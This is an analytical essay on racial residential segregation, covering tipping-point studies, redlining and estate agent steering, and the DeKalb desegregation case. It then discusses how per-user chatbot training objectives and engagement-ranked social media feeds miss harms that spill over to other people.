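The preference figures don't support O'Kelley's word "chose", because Black families who want a neighbourhood that is half Black have not chosen a school that is 90 per cent Black. The figures show conflicting preferences. A street that suits one group does not suit the other and may tip to a mix that neither wanted. A careful reader of Schelling would have recognised this as an emergent effect.

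Explaining the pattern by private moves would not have helped the Black families who brought the case, because the legal test divided causes into official action and private choice. A pattern that arose from thousands of private moves counted as private even if nobody wanted it. To win, the families needed a structural cause, which they had.

In 1976 O'Kelley's predecessor, Newell Edenfield, had found that school officials drew attendance zones in ways that increased segregation. Federal investigators had traced the effects. A zoning change in 1974 took one high school from 35 to 60 per cent Black in a single year. In 1975 officials created another majority-Black high school under a plan that required some pupils to travel more than five miles. An alternative plan would have integrated the school better, with no pupil travelling more than two and a half miles. Officials also concentrated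 Black teachers in mostly Black schools. Several of the elementary schools had faculties that were 40 to 48 per cent Black, compared with 15 per cent across the district.

Amsterdam argues that these decisions changed where people lived as well as where they went to school. Once a school had become recognisably Black, white families who were wary of integration avoided the area. About 35,000 white people moved to suburban DeKalb between 1970 and 1975, but almost none settled in the south-west, where those schools were. Estate agents were already frightening white owners there into selling and steering Black and white buyers to different districts, and schools recognisable by race made both practices easier.

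O'Kelley did consider whether zoning had contributed. An expert for the school district testified that few changes had raised a school's Black share by more than five percentage points, but did not directly discuss the high schools in Edenfield's ruling. Amsterdam puts the increases at two of those schools at 25 and nearly 14 per cent. The families' lawyer repeatedly pointed the Supreme Court to the 1976 ruling. Kennedy did not address it in his opinion, and held that the population changes were not caused by any later action by school officials. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, objected that the Court's own precedents required judges to examine this history.

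It is uncertain how much of the segregation the officials caused. Black pupils rose from under 6 per cent of the district's enrolment in the late 1960s to 18 per cent by 1975, so neighbourhood schools would have changed a good deal under any zones. Amsterdam accepts that some Black newcomers preferred Black neighbourhoods, and his documentary history doesn't estimate how much of the change the zoning produced. But Kennedy's opinion denied that officials had contributed at all after 1969, and a few well-documented cases of zones that added to segregation are enough to refute that.

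The forecast about stable neighbourhoods was also open to dispute. Brookings' *Welcome Neighbors* reports that a mixed community's current level of integration does not seem to predict how its racial make-up will change. On that evidence, a neighbourhood that is half Black is no more likely to lose its white residents than one that is 10 per cent Black. This is hard to reconcile with a simple tipping point, including the thresholds that Card and colleagues reported.

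The courts also probably did not need social science to attribute racial separation to private choice. Hayman and Levit, in *The Constitutional Ghetto* (1993), agree that *Freeman* rests on this premise, but they trace the idea to *Plessy v. Ferguson*. In that 1896 decision, issued 25 years before Schelling was born, the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway cars and held that social equality must come from "a voluntary consent of individuals". The research on preferences may have made this old legal view look more scientific.

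### From explanation to remedy

Over the next two decades federal judges ended more than two hundred desegregation orders, and Amsterdam counts *Freeman* among the decisions that encouraged school districts to request this. In DeKalb, then, the finding that families had chosen their segregation released the district from having to remedy the segregation of its pupils, rather than leading to a remedy aimed at individuals.

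Judge Edenfield, who blamed officials, had chosen the individual remedy earlier. In 1976 he considered two measures. One was a transfer programme that let pupils whose race was the majority at their own school apply to one where it was the minority. Only 96 pupils were using it, partly because the district provided no transport and hardly advertised it. The other measure, proposed by the federal investigators, was to pair majority-Black schools with majority-white ones and combine their pupils. Edenfield ordered the district to improve the transfer programme and rejected the pairing without giving a reason. The transfers reached 6 per cent of the district's pupils by 1987.

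This is a problem for the fourth step because Edenfield had identified a structural cause and still preferred a remedy that depended on each family's initiative. A judge could prefer such a remedy because of cost, politics or caution, whatever the judge believes about the origins of segregation.

Vybornova and Verma's examples give mixed support to their argument. The American Moving to Opportunity experiment fits it, because the experiment helped poor families to leave their neighbourhoods but did nothing about the cost of housing. Denmark's "ghetto laws" fit less well. The government listed housing estates by social and ethnic criteria and used the lists to justify intervening in those estates. According to Vybornova and Verma, officials treated segregation as a problem of the residents' culture. Yet the resulting legislation imposed changes on people's housing, so blaming individuals can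 lead to structural measures, including ones that those individuals do not want.

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein developed a more general version of the claim in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). In the i-frame, a policymaker sees a problem such as obesity or climate change as the sum of people's mistakes and tries to help them choose better within the existing system. In the s-frame, the policymaker changes the system through taxes, regulation or public provision. Chater and Loewenstein had long worked in the i-frame, and they now think this was a mistake because the individual measures had modest effects and attention to them drew support away from larger reforms. They add that companies have encouraged the focus on individuals, as when BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

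Durlauf and colleagues argue that where people's circumstances reinforce one another, a single intervention tends to have a modest effect because the other circumstances counteract it. They cite a review of fifty years of randomised trials of policies to reduce crime, which found few replicable effects, all of them small. But evidence that a measure is weak does not show that it displaces a stronger one.

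David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein tested whether offering a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). The nudge was a default that would enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. Across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, people who also had the nudge available supported the tax less than people who considered the tax alone. The difference disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall.

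That last result suggests that people stopped supporting the tax because they hoped for a painless substitute. But the nudge was both cheap and aimed at individuals. A cheap structural measure, such as a minor change to building regulations, might also have reduced support for the tax. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an easy remedy can displace a costly one, but weaker evidence that it does so because it targets individuals.

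A later paper, *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao, Chater and Loewenstein, 2023), is more directly relevant. In two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people, some participants read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others read about systemic policies, such as taxes and mandates. Those who read about individual policies were more likely to propose further policies of that kind and to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. This comparison can't show whether the first group lost interest in systemic reform or the second group gained it.

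Researchers outside this group have reported results in both directions. Seth Werfel found in 2017 that people in Japan who had just listed their own energy-saving actions were less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, especially if they had done a lot. Sparkman, Attari and Weber, in *Moderating spillover* (2021), found that a focus on personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Perhaps some people treat their own efforts as a contribution already made, and others as a sign of what they care about. Either way, whether an individual measure displaces support for policy depends on how somebody presents it.

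None of these experiments showed participants a model of segregation. Vybornova and Verma's claim would be fairly easy to test in the classroom, where it began. A lecturer could show half the students a board on which households sort themselves by mild preference, and the other half the same final board produced by a lender's refusals, then ask both groups what the city should do. If the first group proposed more advice and moving vouchers and less regulation of lenders than the second, the choice of causes in the model would have changed the remedy. The lecturer could then show a third group the first board and tell them what it leaves out, as Schelling told his readers, to see whether their answers still differed from the second group's.

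## What housing data say about preferences and institutions

If segregation models leave out the more important causes, then laws, lenders and estate agents should account for more of the segregation in American cities than household preferences do. Economists have tried to measure both. Card and colleagues provided well-known evidence for the power of preferences. They searched census data for tipping points and reported one in Chicago at a minority share of only 5.7 per cent, counting everyone except non-Hispanic whites as a minority. A reanalysis of the same data has since reduced that result considerably, largely by examining where the departing white households went.

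### Tipping points, one tract at a time

The unit in both studies is the census tract, an area of about 4,000 people. For each tract, Card and colleagues took the change in the white population over a decade and divided it by the tract's total population at the start. In each city they looked for the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate, and treated it as the candidate tipping point, m*. They then estimated

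Δw = p(m − m*) + d·[m > m*] + controls

where Δw is the change in white population, m is the tract's minority share at the start, p is a smooth curve, and the bracket equals 1 beyond the candidate point and 0 before it. If nothing special happens at m*, d should be close to zero. They used two-thirds of the tracts to find the candidate points and the remaining third to estimate d, because anyone who searches data for a break and then measures it in the same data will tend to exaggerate it.

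They estimated d at −12 percentage points for the 1970s, −14 for the 1980s and −7 for the 1990s. In Chicago in the 1970s the drop was about 30 points. White residents seemed to stay until a tract reached the threshold and then leave in large numbers, as in Schelling's tipping model.

Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, plotted Chicago's tracts individually instead of averaging those with similar minority shares. Among tracts with minority shares below the 5.7 per cent threshold, which should have been fairly stable, some lost nearly all their white residents, while others gained more than three times their original population in new white residents. The fast-growing tracts were mostly thinly populated suburbs, and the shrinking ones tended to be dense city tracts next to areas already past the threshold.

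Suburban growth can make d negative without anybody leaving. Suppose two suburbs have 1,000 residents each, and the minority share is 4 per cent in one and 8 per cent in the other. Builders put up houses in both, and 500 white people move to the first and 300 to the second. The white population has grown by 50 per cent of the original total population in the first suburb and 30 per cent in the second, so a regression with a threshold between them would show a drop of 20 points, even though both suburbs have become slightly whiter. Davis and colleagues call this biased white suburbanisation. It may well involve racial avoidance, since more white people chose the whiter suburb, but it isn't tipping, in which white residents leave to get away from minority neighbours.

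Card and colleagues noticed part of the problem. They wrote that their model lacked housing supply, and they ran a separate estimate for tracts that had almost no open land left in the 1990s. In those tracts, the white population dropped by 4.7 points at the threshold, and minority newcomers fully offset the loss. In the whole sample, the drop was 7.3 points, mostly from slower population growth. But they also found that tipping was, if anything, strongest far from existing minority areas, and concluded that the outward spread of those areas could not explain tipping. Tracts far from minority areas are disproportionately suburban, so new building would distort the estimate most there.

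In census data, Schelling's "someplace else" is often another tract in the same sample, which is easy to miss when looking at one tract at a time. A family that left the South Side of Chicago for a new suburb could therefore count twice, as a loss in a tract above the threshold and as a gain in one below it.

### Effects that cross tract boundaries

The model that Davis and colleagues use has households choosing among all the tracts in a city. Apart from a random personal taste, tract j is worth

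u_rj = −α_r·log(p_j) + β_r·Σ_k w_jk·s_rk + η_rj

to a household of group r. Here p_j is the rent, α_r is the group's sensitivity to rent, s_rk is the group's share of tract k, β_r is how much its members value neighbours of their own group, and η_rj is anything else that attracts them to the tract or keeps them away. The weights w_jk add up to 1 and fall with distance. If tract j has all the weight, households care only about their own tract, as in Schelling's bounded neighbourhood. If nearby tracts have some of it, the model works like his checkerboard.

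Davis and colleagues simulated a city of 400 tracts in which 80 per cent of households were white. The white households wanted white neighbours and the others were indifferent. In one version, households gave about 45 per cent of the weight to their own tract, 28 per cent to the eight surrounding tracts and 27 per cent to the rest of the city. In the other, they cared only about their own tract. From the same random start, minority neighbourhoods formed large clusters in the first version but stayed scattered in the second. When the researchers then raised the city's minority share from 20 to 25 per cent, sudden racial change occurred at the edges of the clusters in the first version and throughout the city in the second.

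Real cities look like the version with spillovers. More than half of the tracts whose white share fell by at least 25 percentage points in the 1970s lay directly on the border between a white cluster and a minority one. The figure rises to about 80 per cent if we include tracts connected to the border by an unbroken chain of tracts with similar declines.

How much of the tipping estimates holds up depends on the version of the paper. In a draft of July 2024, Davis and colleagues replaced the curve that Card and colleagues had fitted to all tracts with local linear regression. This method fits straight lines to the tracts just on either side of the threshold, so tracts far from it cannot distort the result. The jumps for the 1980s and 1990s were no longer statistically significant. Davis and colleagues then excluded tracts whose population had grown by more than 60 per cent in a decade, about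 7 per cent of tracts in the 1970s, because tipping theory makes no prediction about booming suburbs. After this exclusion, all three jumps became "precisely measured zeros".

The April 2025 version no longer relies on the cap. Davis and colleagues report that a local linear method still gives jumps indistinguishable from zero, but they concede that the method may require too sharp a break. They return to the original curve and fit it separately to three kinds of tract. "Urban" means more than 1,000 people per square kilometre, and "near" means within two tracts of the border of a minority cluster.

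| Decade | All tracts | Urban, near a minority cluster | Other urban | Suburban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −12.1 | −6.8 | −1.8* | −13.8 |
| 1980s | −13.6 | −2.3 | −0.8* | −19.6 |
| 1990s | −7.3 | −5.4 | −3.9 | −3.3* |

The figures are jumps in the white population at the tipping point, as a percentage of the tract's starting population, and an asterisk marks those statistically indistinguishable from zero. The suburbs have the largest jumps in the first two decades, although few suburbs underwent drastic racial change. In the 1970s, 3.8 per cent of suburban tracts lost more than 25 points of their white share, compared with 24.8 per cent of urban tracts near a minority cluster. In the latest version, from September 2025, Davis and colleagues still find that the average jump near minority clusters is less than half the earlier pooled estimate. Tipping therefore still appears in the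 data, but it is much weaker than the Chicago graph suggested.

In the simulations, white households' strong preference for white neighbours still produces the clusters. But the model defines "preference" very broadly. Davis and colleagues say in a footnote that β_r also covers any neighbourhood feature that changes with racial mix. If banks stop lending in a tract as its Black share rises, and white owners leave because they can no longer sell to anyone who needs a mortgage, their departure counts as a racial preference in the model. Discrimination that keeps Black households out of a tract regardless of its mix would go into η_rj, which the model takes as given. Change would also be concentrated along borders if estate agents opened neighbourhoods to Black buyers one at a time, each next to the last, so this pattern doesn't show whether preferences or institutions are responsible. Davis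 and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for spillovers is not causal.

Narrower comparisons give better evidence of preferences. Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, found that both Black and white homeowners were more likely to move after someone of a different race moved in next door, and that income differences did not explain this. One new neighbour rarely changes a lending rule or a school boundary, so this response is hard to attribute to an institution.

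### Lenders and estate agents

The dispute over redlining has a similar difficulty with units. Aaronson and colleagues compared places on either side of the borders between grades on the 1930s federal maps. Because the mapmakers often drew those borders where neighbourhoods already differed, the researchers used statistical matching to find fairer comparisons. They also compared cities just large enough for the government to map with cities just too small, and reached broadly similar conclusions. They roughly estimate that redlining could account for 40 to 50 per cent of the gap in house values between neighbourhoods with different grades. That is a large effect on wealth, but it does not measure how much segregation the maps caused.

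Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that the redlining maps get too much of the blame. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which drew the maps, lent widely in poor neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) refused from its beginnings to insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. It did this before the maps existed, using its own methods, and changed little afterwards. They conclude that the maps had little effect on where the Corporation lent or the FHA insured mortgages. A related study, summarised in the NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), found that the maps locked in existing segregation rather than creating it.

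Both groups could be right, since Fishback and colleagues studied federal mortgages in the 1930s and Aaronson and colleagues studied what happened to neighbourhoods over the following decades. But if the maps did not redirect federal loans, they must have affected neighbourhoods some other way, perhaps through private lenders. If the FHA was mainly responsible, the explanation is still institutional but involves a different institution. A comparison across map borders could even miss most of the harm, because if the FHA refused mortgages on both sides of a street, the two sides would look alike however badly the refusals had damaged the whole district.

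Estate agents are easier to test because researchers can send them people who pretend to be customers. In 2012 the US housing department ran thousands of paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, in which a white tester and a minority tester with matched finances asked about the same homes. Agents showed Black testers posing as buyers about 18 per cent fewer homes than they showed their white partners. In *Sorting or Steering* (2022), Peter Christensen and Christopher Timmins analysed the tests and found that agents steered minority testers towards neighbourhoods with less economic opportunity and more crime and pollution.

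The testers' preferences cannot explain the difference, because both members of a pair had made the same request. This is very clear evidence of an institutional barrier. But 18 per cent fewer homes does not imply 18 per cent more segregation. The testers never bought anything, so the size of the effect on actual segregation depends on how closely real buyers follow an agent's suggestions.

### Moving one family and moving thousands

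Vybornova and Verma give Moving to Opportunity as an example of an individual remedy for a systemic problem. It is also the best-known experiment on how neighbourhoods affect people. From 1994 to 1998 the US government held a lottery among about 4,600 families in public housing in poor areas of five cities. Some won housing vouchers that they could use only in tracts with a poverty rate below 10 per cent, others won ordinary vouchers, and a control group received neither. Early follow-ups found better health among adults but no clear gain in their earnings, and critics of the programme often cite only these early results.

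Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz later linked the families to tax records in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016). Children who were under 13 when their families used the restricted voucher earned about $3,500 (31 per cent) more a year in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group, and were more likely to attend college. Those who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have done slightly worse. A remedy aimed at individual families therefore worked very well for the younger children.

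The criticism is stronger when it is about scale. Davis and colleagues call the programme a "zero measure" experiment, meaning that too few families moved to alter the places they moved to. The families' results therefore show how a neighbourhood affects newcomers, but they provide little evidence of what happens to a neighbourhood when many people move in. Comparing voucher holders with the control group also requires the no-interference assumption, which is reasonable for a few thousand families spread over five large cities. It would fail if a city gave vouchers to everyone in public housing, because rents in low-poverty tracts would rise unless builders added homes, and some existing residents might leave. *Investigating the American Dream* (Fogli, Guerrieri and Prato, 2026) links segregation to inequality through children's gains from exposure to their neighbours. If children do gain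 this way, a policy that changes the neighbours also changes the gain.

Davis and colleagues warn that such responses could undo some or all of the benefits. Their estimates make this less worrying for urban tracts far from minority clusters, where passing the supposed tipping point reduced the white population by less than 4 points. Tracts at the border look more fragile. A separate team, Davis, Gregory and Hartley, is more pessimistic. They estimate that racial preferences are strong enough to make the current mix of neighbourhoods unstable. The voucher lottery can't be used to test these forecasts because it never moved enough people into one place. A city could test them by offering vouchers to many families in some areas and few in others, then tracking both the existing residents and the families who move.

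### Dividing segregation among its causes

*Housing Market Channels of Segregation* (Li, 2021) is the most direct attempt to compare the two kinds of cause. Li estimated how Black and white families in major American cities chose neighbourhoods in 1940, using the arrival of rural migrants to separate the effect of a neighbourhood's racial mix from that of its other features. White families would pay a great deal to avoid Black neighbours, but constraints on where Black families could live still explained about half of the segregation between neighbourhoods.

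Half is far too much for a model of segregation to leave out, but it doesn't show that institutions outweighed preferences. Li's constraints include implicit ones, some of which may not have been institutional. For example, a threat from a neighbour can keep a family out as effectively as a covenant.

Preferences can be credited with the other half only if the two causes act independently. Suppose a city scores 80 on some scale of segregation when white households avoid Black neighbours and lenders also exclude Black buyers. It would score 30 with avoidance alone, 20 with exclusion alone, and 0 with neither. Ending exclusion would therefore lower the score by 50, or 63 per cent, and ending avoidance would lower it by 60, or 75 per cent. If each cause is credited with the drop from ending it, the shares add up to 138 per cent, because 30 of the 80 points exist only when both causes are present.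 Splitting those 30 points equally would credit avoidance with 45 points and exclusion with 35, which add up to 80, but neither number would predict how far segregation would fall if that cause ended.

The interaction is plausible in real cities. If lenders and covenants close most of a city to Black families, those families must all look for homes in the few neighbourhoods that remain open. White residents there who would have accepted a moderate change may leave when it comes all at once. But in a column that Naked Capitalism republished as *Why US Cities Are Segregated by Race* (2016), the economists Allison Shertzer and Randall Walsh argue that white relocation might have segregated American cities even without discrimination in the housing market. They add that barriers helped determine where Black neighbourhoods formed, and that removing them may not reverse segregation while white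 households keep moving away. This corresponds to the score of 30 that remains in the imaginary city after exclusion ends. Exclusion could still have made the city much more segregated than avoidance alone would have.

Preferences are also hard to separate from the options people have. Blair (2023), in *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, estimated tipping points for 38,000 census tracts between 1970 and 2010. At first, a metropolitan area's average tipping point was more closely related to its residents' racial attitudes than to the other places they could live, but later the reverse was true. Two households with identical attitudes may therefore behave differently because only one has an affordable suburb to move to, and governments and lenders help decide which households have that option.

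The amount of segregation to be explained depends on the size of the areas used to measure it. Logan and Parman (2025), in *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, calculate the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move to spread both groups evenly. For Black and white Americans in 2020, it was 0.24 across states, 0.42 across counties, 0.59 across census tracts and 0.67 across blocks. Using larger areas will make rules that separate whole suburbs seem more important relative to preferences about who lives next door. Tracts are also not neutral units, since the Census Bureau's 1958 manual advised drawing them around people of similar race or nationality where practicable.

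Researchers can still estimate the effect of changing one cause if they state which others they hold fixed. They can also estimate the combined effect of changing two causes if their model includes both. In *The Impact of Racial Segregation on College Attainment in Spatial Equilibrium*, Gregory, Kozlowski and Rubinton (2024) built a model with a wage gap between Black and white workers, preferences about neighbours' race, and extra barriers to moving. With a model like this, researchers can remove the barriers alone, the preferences alone, and both together, and publish all three results instead of a single percentage for each cause.

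## Training objectives that score one user at a time

The Moving to Opportunity lottery moved too few families to show what would happen to rents and neighbours if everyone moved. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem because they train a chatbot on judgements of one answer to one person, then release it to millions of people, where an answer to one person may affect others. The mathematics of the training objective helps to show which harms this procedure must miss and which it misses only because nobody has measured them.

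### The objective and its symbols

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe its first step, in which raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer. Developers typically use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer y to any prompt x a score r(x, y), with higher scores for the kinds of answer people tend to prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to make the following quantity as large as possible:

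J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

- π is the chatbot in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.
- E is an average over a fixed collection of prompts and, for the reward, over the answers the chatbot gives to them.
- π_ref is the reference model, usually the same chatbot before this stage of training.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model. It is zero if they are identical.
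- β sets how much the drift counts against the reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well.

The reward depends on one prompt and one answer, and has no term for what anybody else received. In effect, the causal unit is the single answer. The best solution therefore has a simple form, which developers could in principle work out separately for each prompt:

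π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best answers to x don't depend on how many people ask about something else or what answers they get.

The penalty depends on the whole spread of answers to a prompt, so it preserves some variety. Suppose the reference model suggests two essay topics equally often, and the reward model scores one at 1.1 and the other at 1.0. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model suggests the better topic 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0.02, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. Any variety that survives comes from the reference model, and the objective does not reward variety itself.

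### When one person's answer affects another's

To include other people, let u(y, m) be how well a user fares with answer y when m is the distribution of everyone's outputs. Suppose a developer changes the answer given to one user from y to y′, which changes the distribution from m to m′. The total welfare of all users changes by

[ u(y′, m) − u(y, m) ] + Σ_j [ u(y_j, m′) − u(y_j, m) ]

where y_j is user j's answer after the change. The first bracket is the direct effect on the user whose answer changed, with the distribution held fixed. The sum is the spillover through m.

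The spillover from one answer can be as large as its direct effect, however many users there are. One answer among a million hardly changes m, but that small change affects a million people, and a millionth of a harm to each of them adds up to one whole harm.

A traffic problem like one the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920 shows how scoring one user at a time can go wrong. Every morning, 100 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by either a ring road or a bridge. The ring road always takes 60 minutes. The bridge takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so it takes 30 minutes with 50 drivers and 60 minutes with all 100. At first the drivers split evenly, and the average journey is 45 minutes.

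Now one driver on the ring road asks an assistant for the fastest route. If the other 99 stay where they are, the bridge will take 30.6 minutes, so the assistant recommends it and the driver saves 29.4 minutes. The next driver to ask saves 28.8 minutes, and so on. The last driver would take 60 minutes on either route. If the assistant sends that driver over the bridge too, everyone takes 60 minutes. The 50 drivers who originally used the bridge each lose half an hour, and the other 50 gain nothing.

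Each piece of advice was correct when the assistant gave it but left out the delay to other drivers. The first driver to switch saved 29.4 minutes and delayed each of the 50 drivers already on the bridge by 0.6 minutes, a total of 30 minutes. The net loss was small at first but grew with every switch. The 99th driver on the bridge saved 0.6 minutes and delayed the others by a total of 58.8 minutes.

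This failure comes from judging each piece of advice as though nobody else's route would change. Adding up the results for individual users does not cause it, because all the drivers are users, and anyone who measured the average journey after the full roll-out would find that it had risen from 45 minutes to 60.

A developer has to compare whole mornings or whole cities, though. On any morning when fewer than 100 drivers take the bridge, they arrive sooner than the drivers on the ring road. A developer who compared journeys within the same morning would therefore conclude that the assistant should recommend the bridge more often, even with perfect data on every driver.

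A better score would add the delay a driver causes others to that driver's own travel time, at 0.6 minutes for each other driver on the bridge. When 49 drivers are on the bridge, the next one would score 30 + 29.4 = 59.4, which is better than the ring road's 60. When 50 are on it, the next would score 30.6 + 30 = 60.6, so the assistant would stop sending drivers to the bridge at the even split. This score still rates one driver at a time, but calculating it requires knowing how many other drivers are on the bridge.

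On any given morning, however, half the drivers would get advice that adds almost half an hour to their trip. If they took turns, everyone would average 45 minutes instead of 60, but a driver whose assistant broke the arrangement would arrive even sooner. Rival companies might therefore find it hard to keep to the even split. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about AI systems that act for different people in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*. In their example, systems represent a charity, two governments and a logistics firm after an earthquake. All of them are trying to deliver aid, but each also serves its own client's priorities, and the result may be bad for the people who need the aid.

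### Four kinds of omitted harm

Critics of per-user objectives often list several harms together, although the objective leaves them out for different reasons.

| Harm | Example | Can r(x, y) include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later harm to the same user | Reassurance puts off a hard decision | Yes, if somebody measures the later result |
| Harm to non-users | A letter slanders a neighbour | Yes, if raters count it |
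| Loss of a population property | A thousand students get one essay topic | No |
| Harm with a structural cause | A lender's rule limits where a family can buy | Only the answer's effect under the existing rule |

Later harm to the user is mostly a measurement problem. A developer could ask people six weeks later whether they regretted following the advice, then train the reward model to predict their answers. To capture harm that builds up gradually, the developer would also have to score a longer stretch of use. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably busy may be fine, but weeks of similar reassurance can delay an honest look at the relationship. The same formula can penalise this pattern if y is a whole series of conversations instead of a single reply.

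Raters can often see harm to non-users in a single answer. If they ignore an answer that slanders the user's neighbour, the fault lies in their instructions or their judgement, and the formula for the training objective would not have to change.

The loss of a population property is different, because no fixed score for single answers can represent it. Suppose a share m of students get topic A and the rest get topic B. Their average reward is

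m · r(A) + (1 − m) · r(B)

which is a straight line in m. Variety is zero if everyone gets A, zero if everyone gets B, and greatest halfway between, so no straight line can represent it. If raters mark down A because too many students are using it, the reward is highest when everyone switches to B. The traffic problem has the same structure. If m is the share of drivers on the bridge, the average journey takes 60(1 − m) + 60m² minutes, a curve whose lowest point is at one half. Developers can represent such effects only if they let the score depend on m, as the charge for delays does, or score many answers together.

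A structural cause enters the objective only as part of the prompt, x. Suppose a family asks where it can afford to buy a home, and lenders refuse mortgages in some districts. Raters can reward the answer that serves the family best under those refusals, and can also reward one that explains how to challenge an unlawful refusal. But the objective averages over a fixed collection of prompts, so it has no term for what would happen if the lenders changed their rules. The refusals appear in x as a fact about the user's circumstances, much as the effect of an exclusionary law looked like a fact about people in the income equation of Durlauf and colleagues.

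Some harms belong to more than one kind. When a better cover letter wins someone a job that another applicant would have got, a rater could at least roughly account for the harm to the rejected applicant. But if every applicant gets an equally polished letter, employers may also lose a way to tell them apart, and a rater could not judge this without knowing how many other people received similar letters.

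### Evidence from social media feeds

Social media companies have used per-user objectives for longer than chatbot developers have, and researchers have tested the results more thoroughly. An engagement-based feed ranks posts by how likely a particular user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all the posts in random order. The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more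 hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political posts lower (by 0.18 standard deviations). Part of the problem is therefore that clicks are a poor measure of what people say they value.

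Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that showed each person the ten posts they most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Many readers apparently don't object to such attacks, and the people harmed by them have no say in the reader's ratings. Measuring users' wishes more accurately did not remove a harm to others that the users were willing to accept.

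Hostile content fell sharply when the ranking instead broke ties between equally popular posts in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This variant still ranked one person's feed at a time, which fits the view that raters can include harm to others if asked. However, the pool of posts was small, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of it. From a larger pool, users might have picked polite posts from the other side.

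In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such feeds change people's attitudes, using an experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign and installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

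The researchers measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the milder feed, but this difference was gone by the survey after the experiment.

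*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much longer experiment. The researchers divided 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer into a control group and five groups whose feeds were each ranked in a different new way for up to six months. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or appealed to both parties, while another added news from credible sources. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

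These effects are small, and earlier experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation. Those experiments made cruder changes, such as switching to a chronological feed or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. A chronological feed may still contain many hostile posts, so the results don't rule out an effect of hostile content itself.

Both sets of researchers changed the feeds of a small number of people among millions of users, so in the notation above, y changed while m stayed almost the same. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. They expect a larger benefit, because less hostile people would share fewer hostile posts, and journalists and politicians would have less reason to write them. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to imitate whatever the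 new classifier scores highly. The platform's ranking rule is a structural cause here, and the responses of users and writers to one another would produce an emergent effect that nobody has yet measured at full scale.

An algorithmic feed may also continue to affect people after they stop using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. According to Nature Asia, the people who started using the algorithm engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed. People who follow new accounts while using the algorithm will still see those accounts' posts in a chronological feed, so the algorithm can continue to influence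 what they read.

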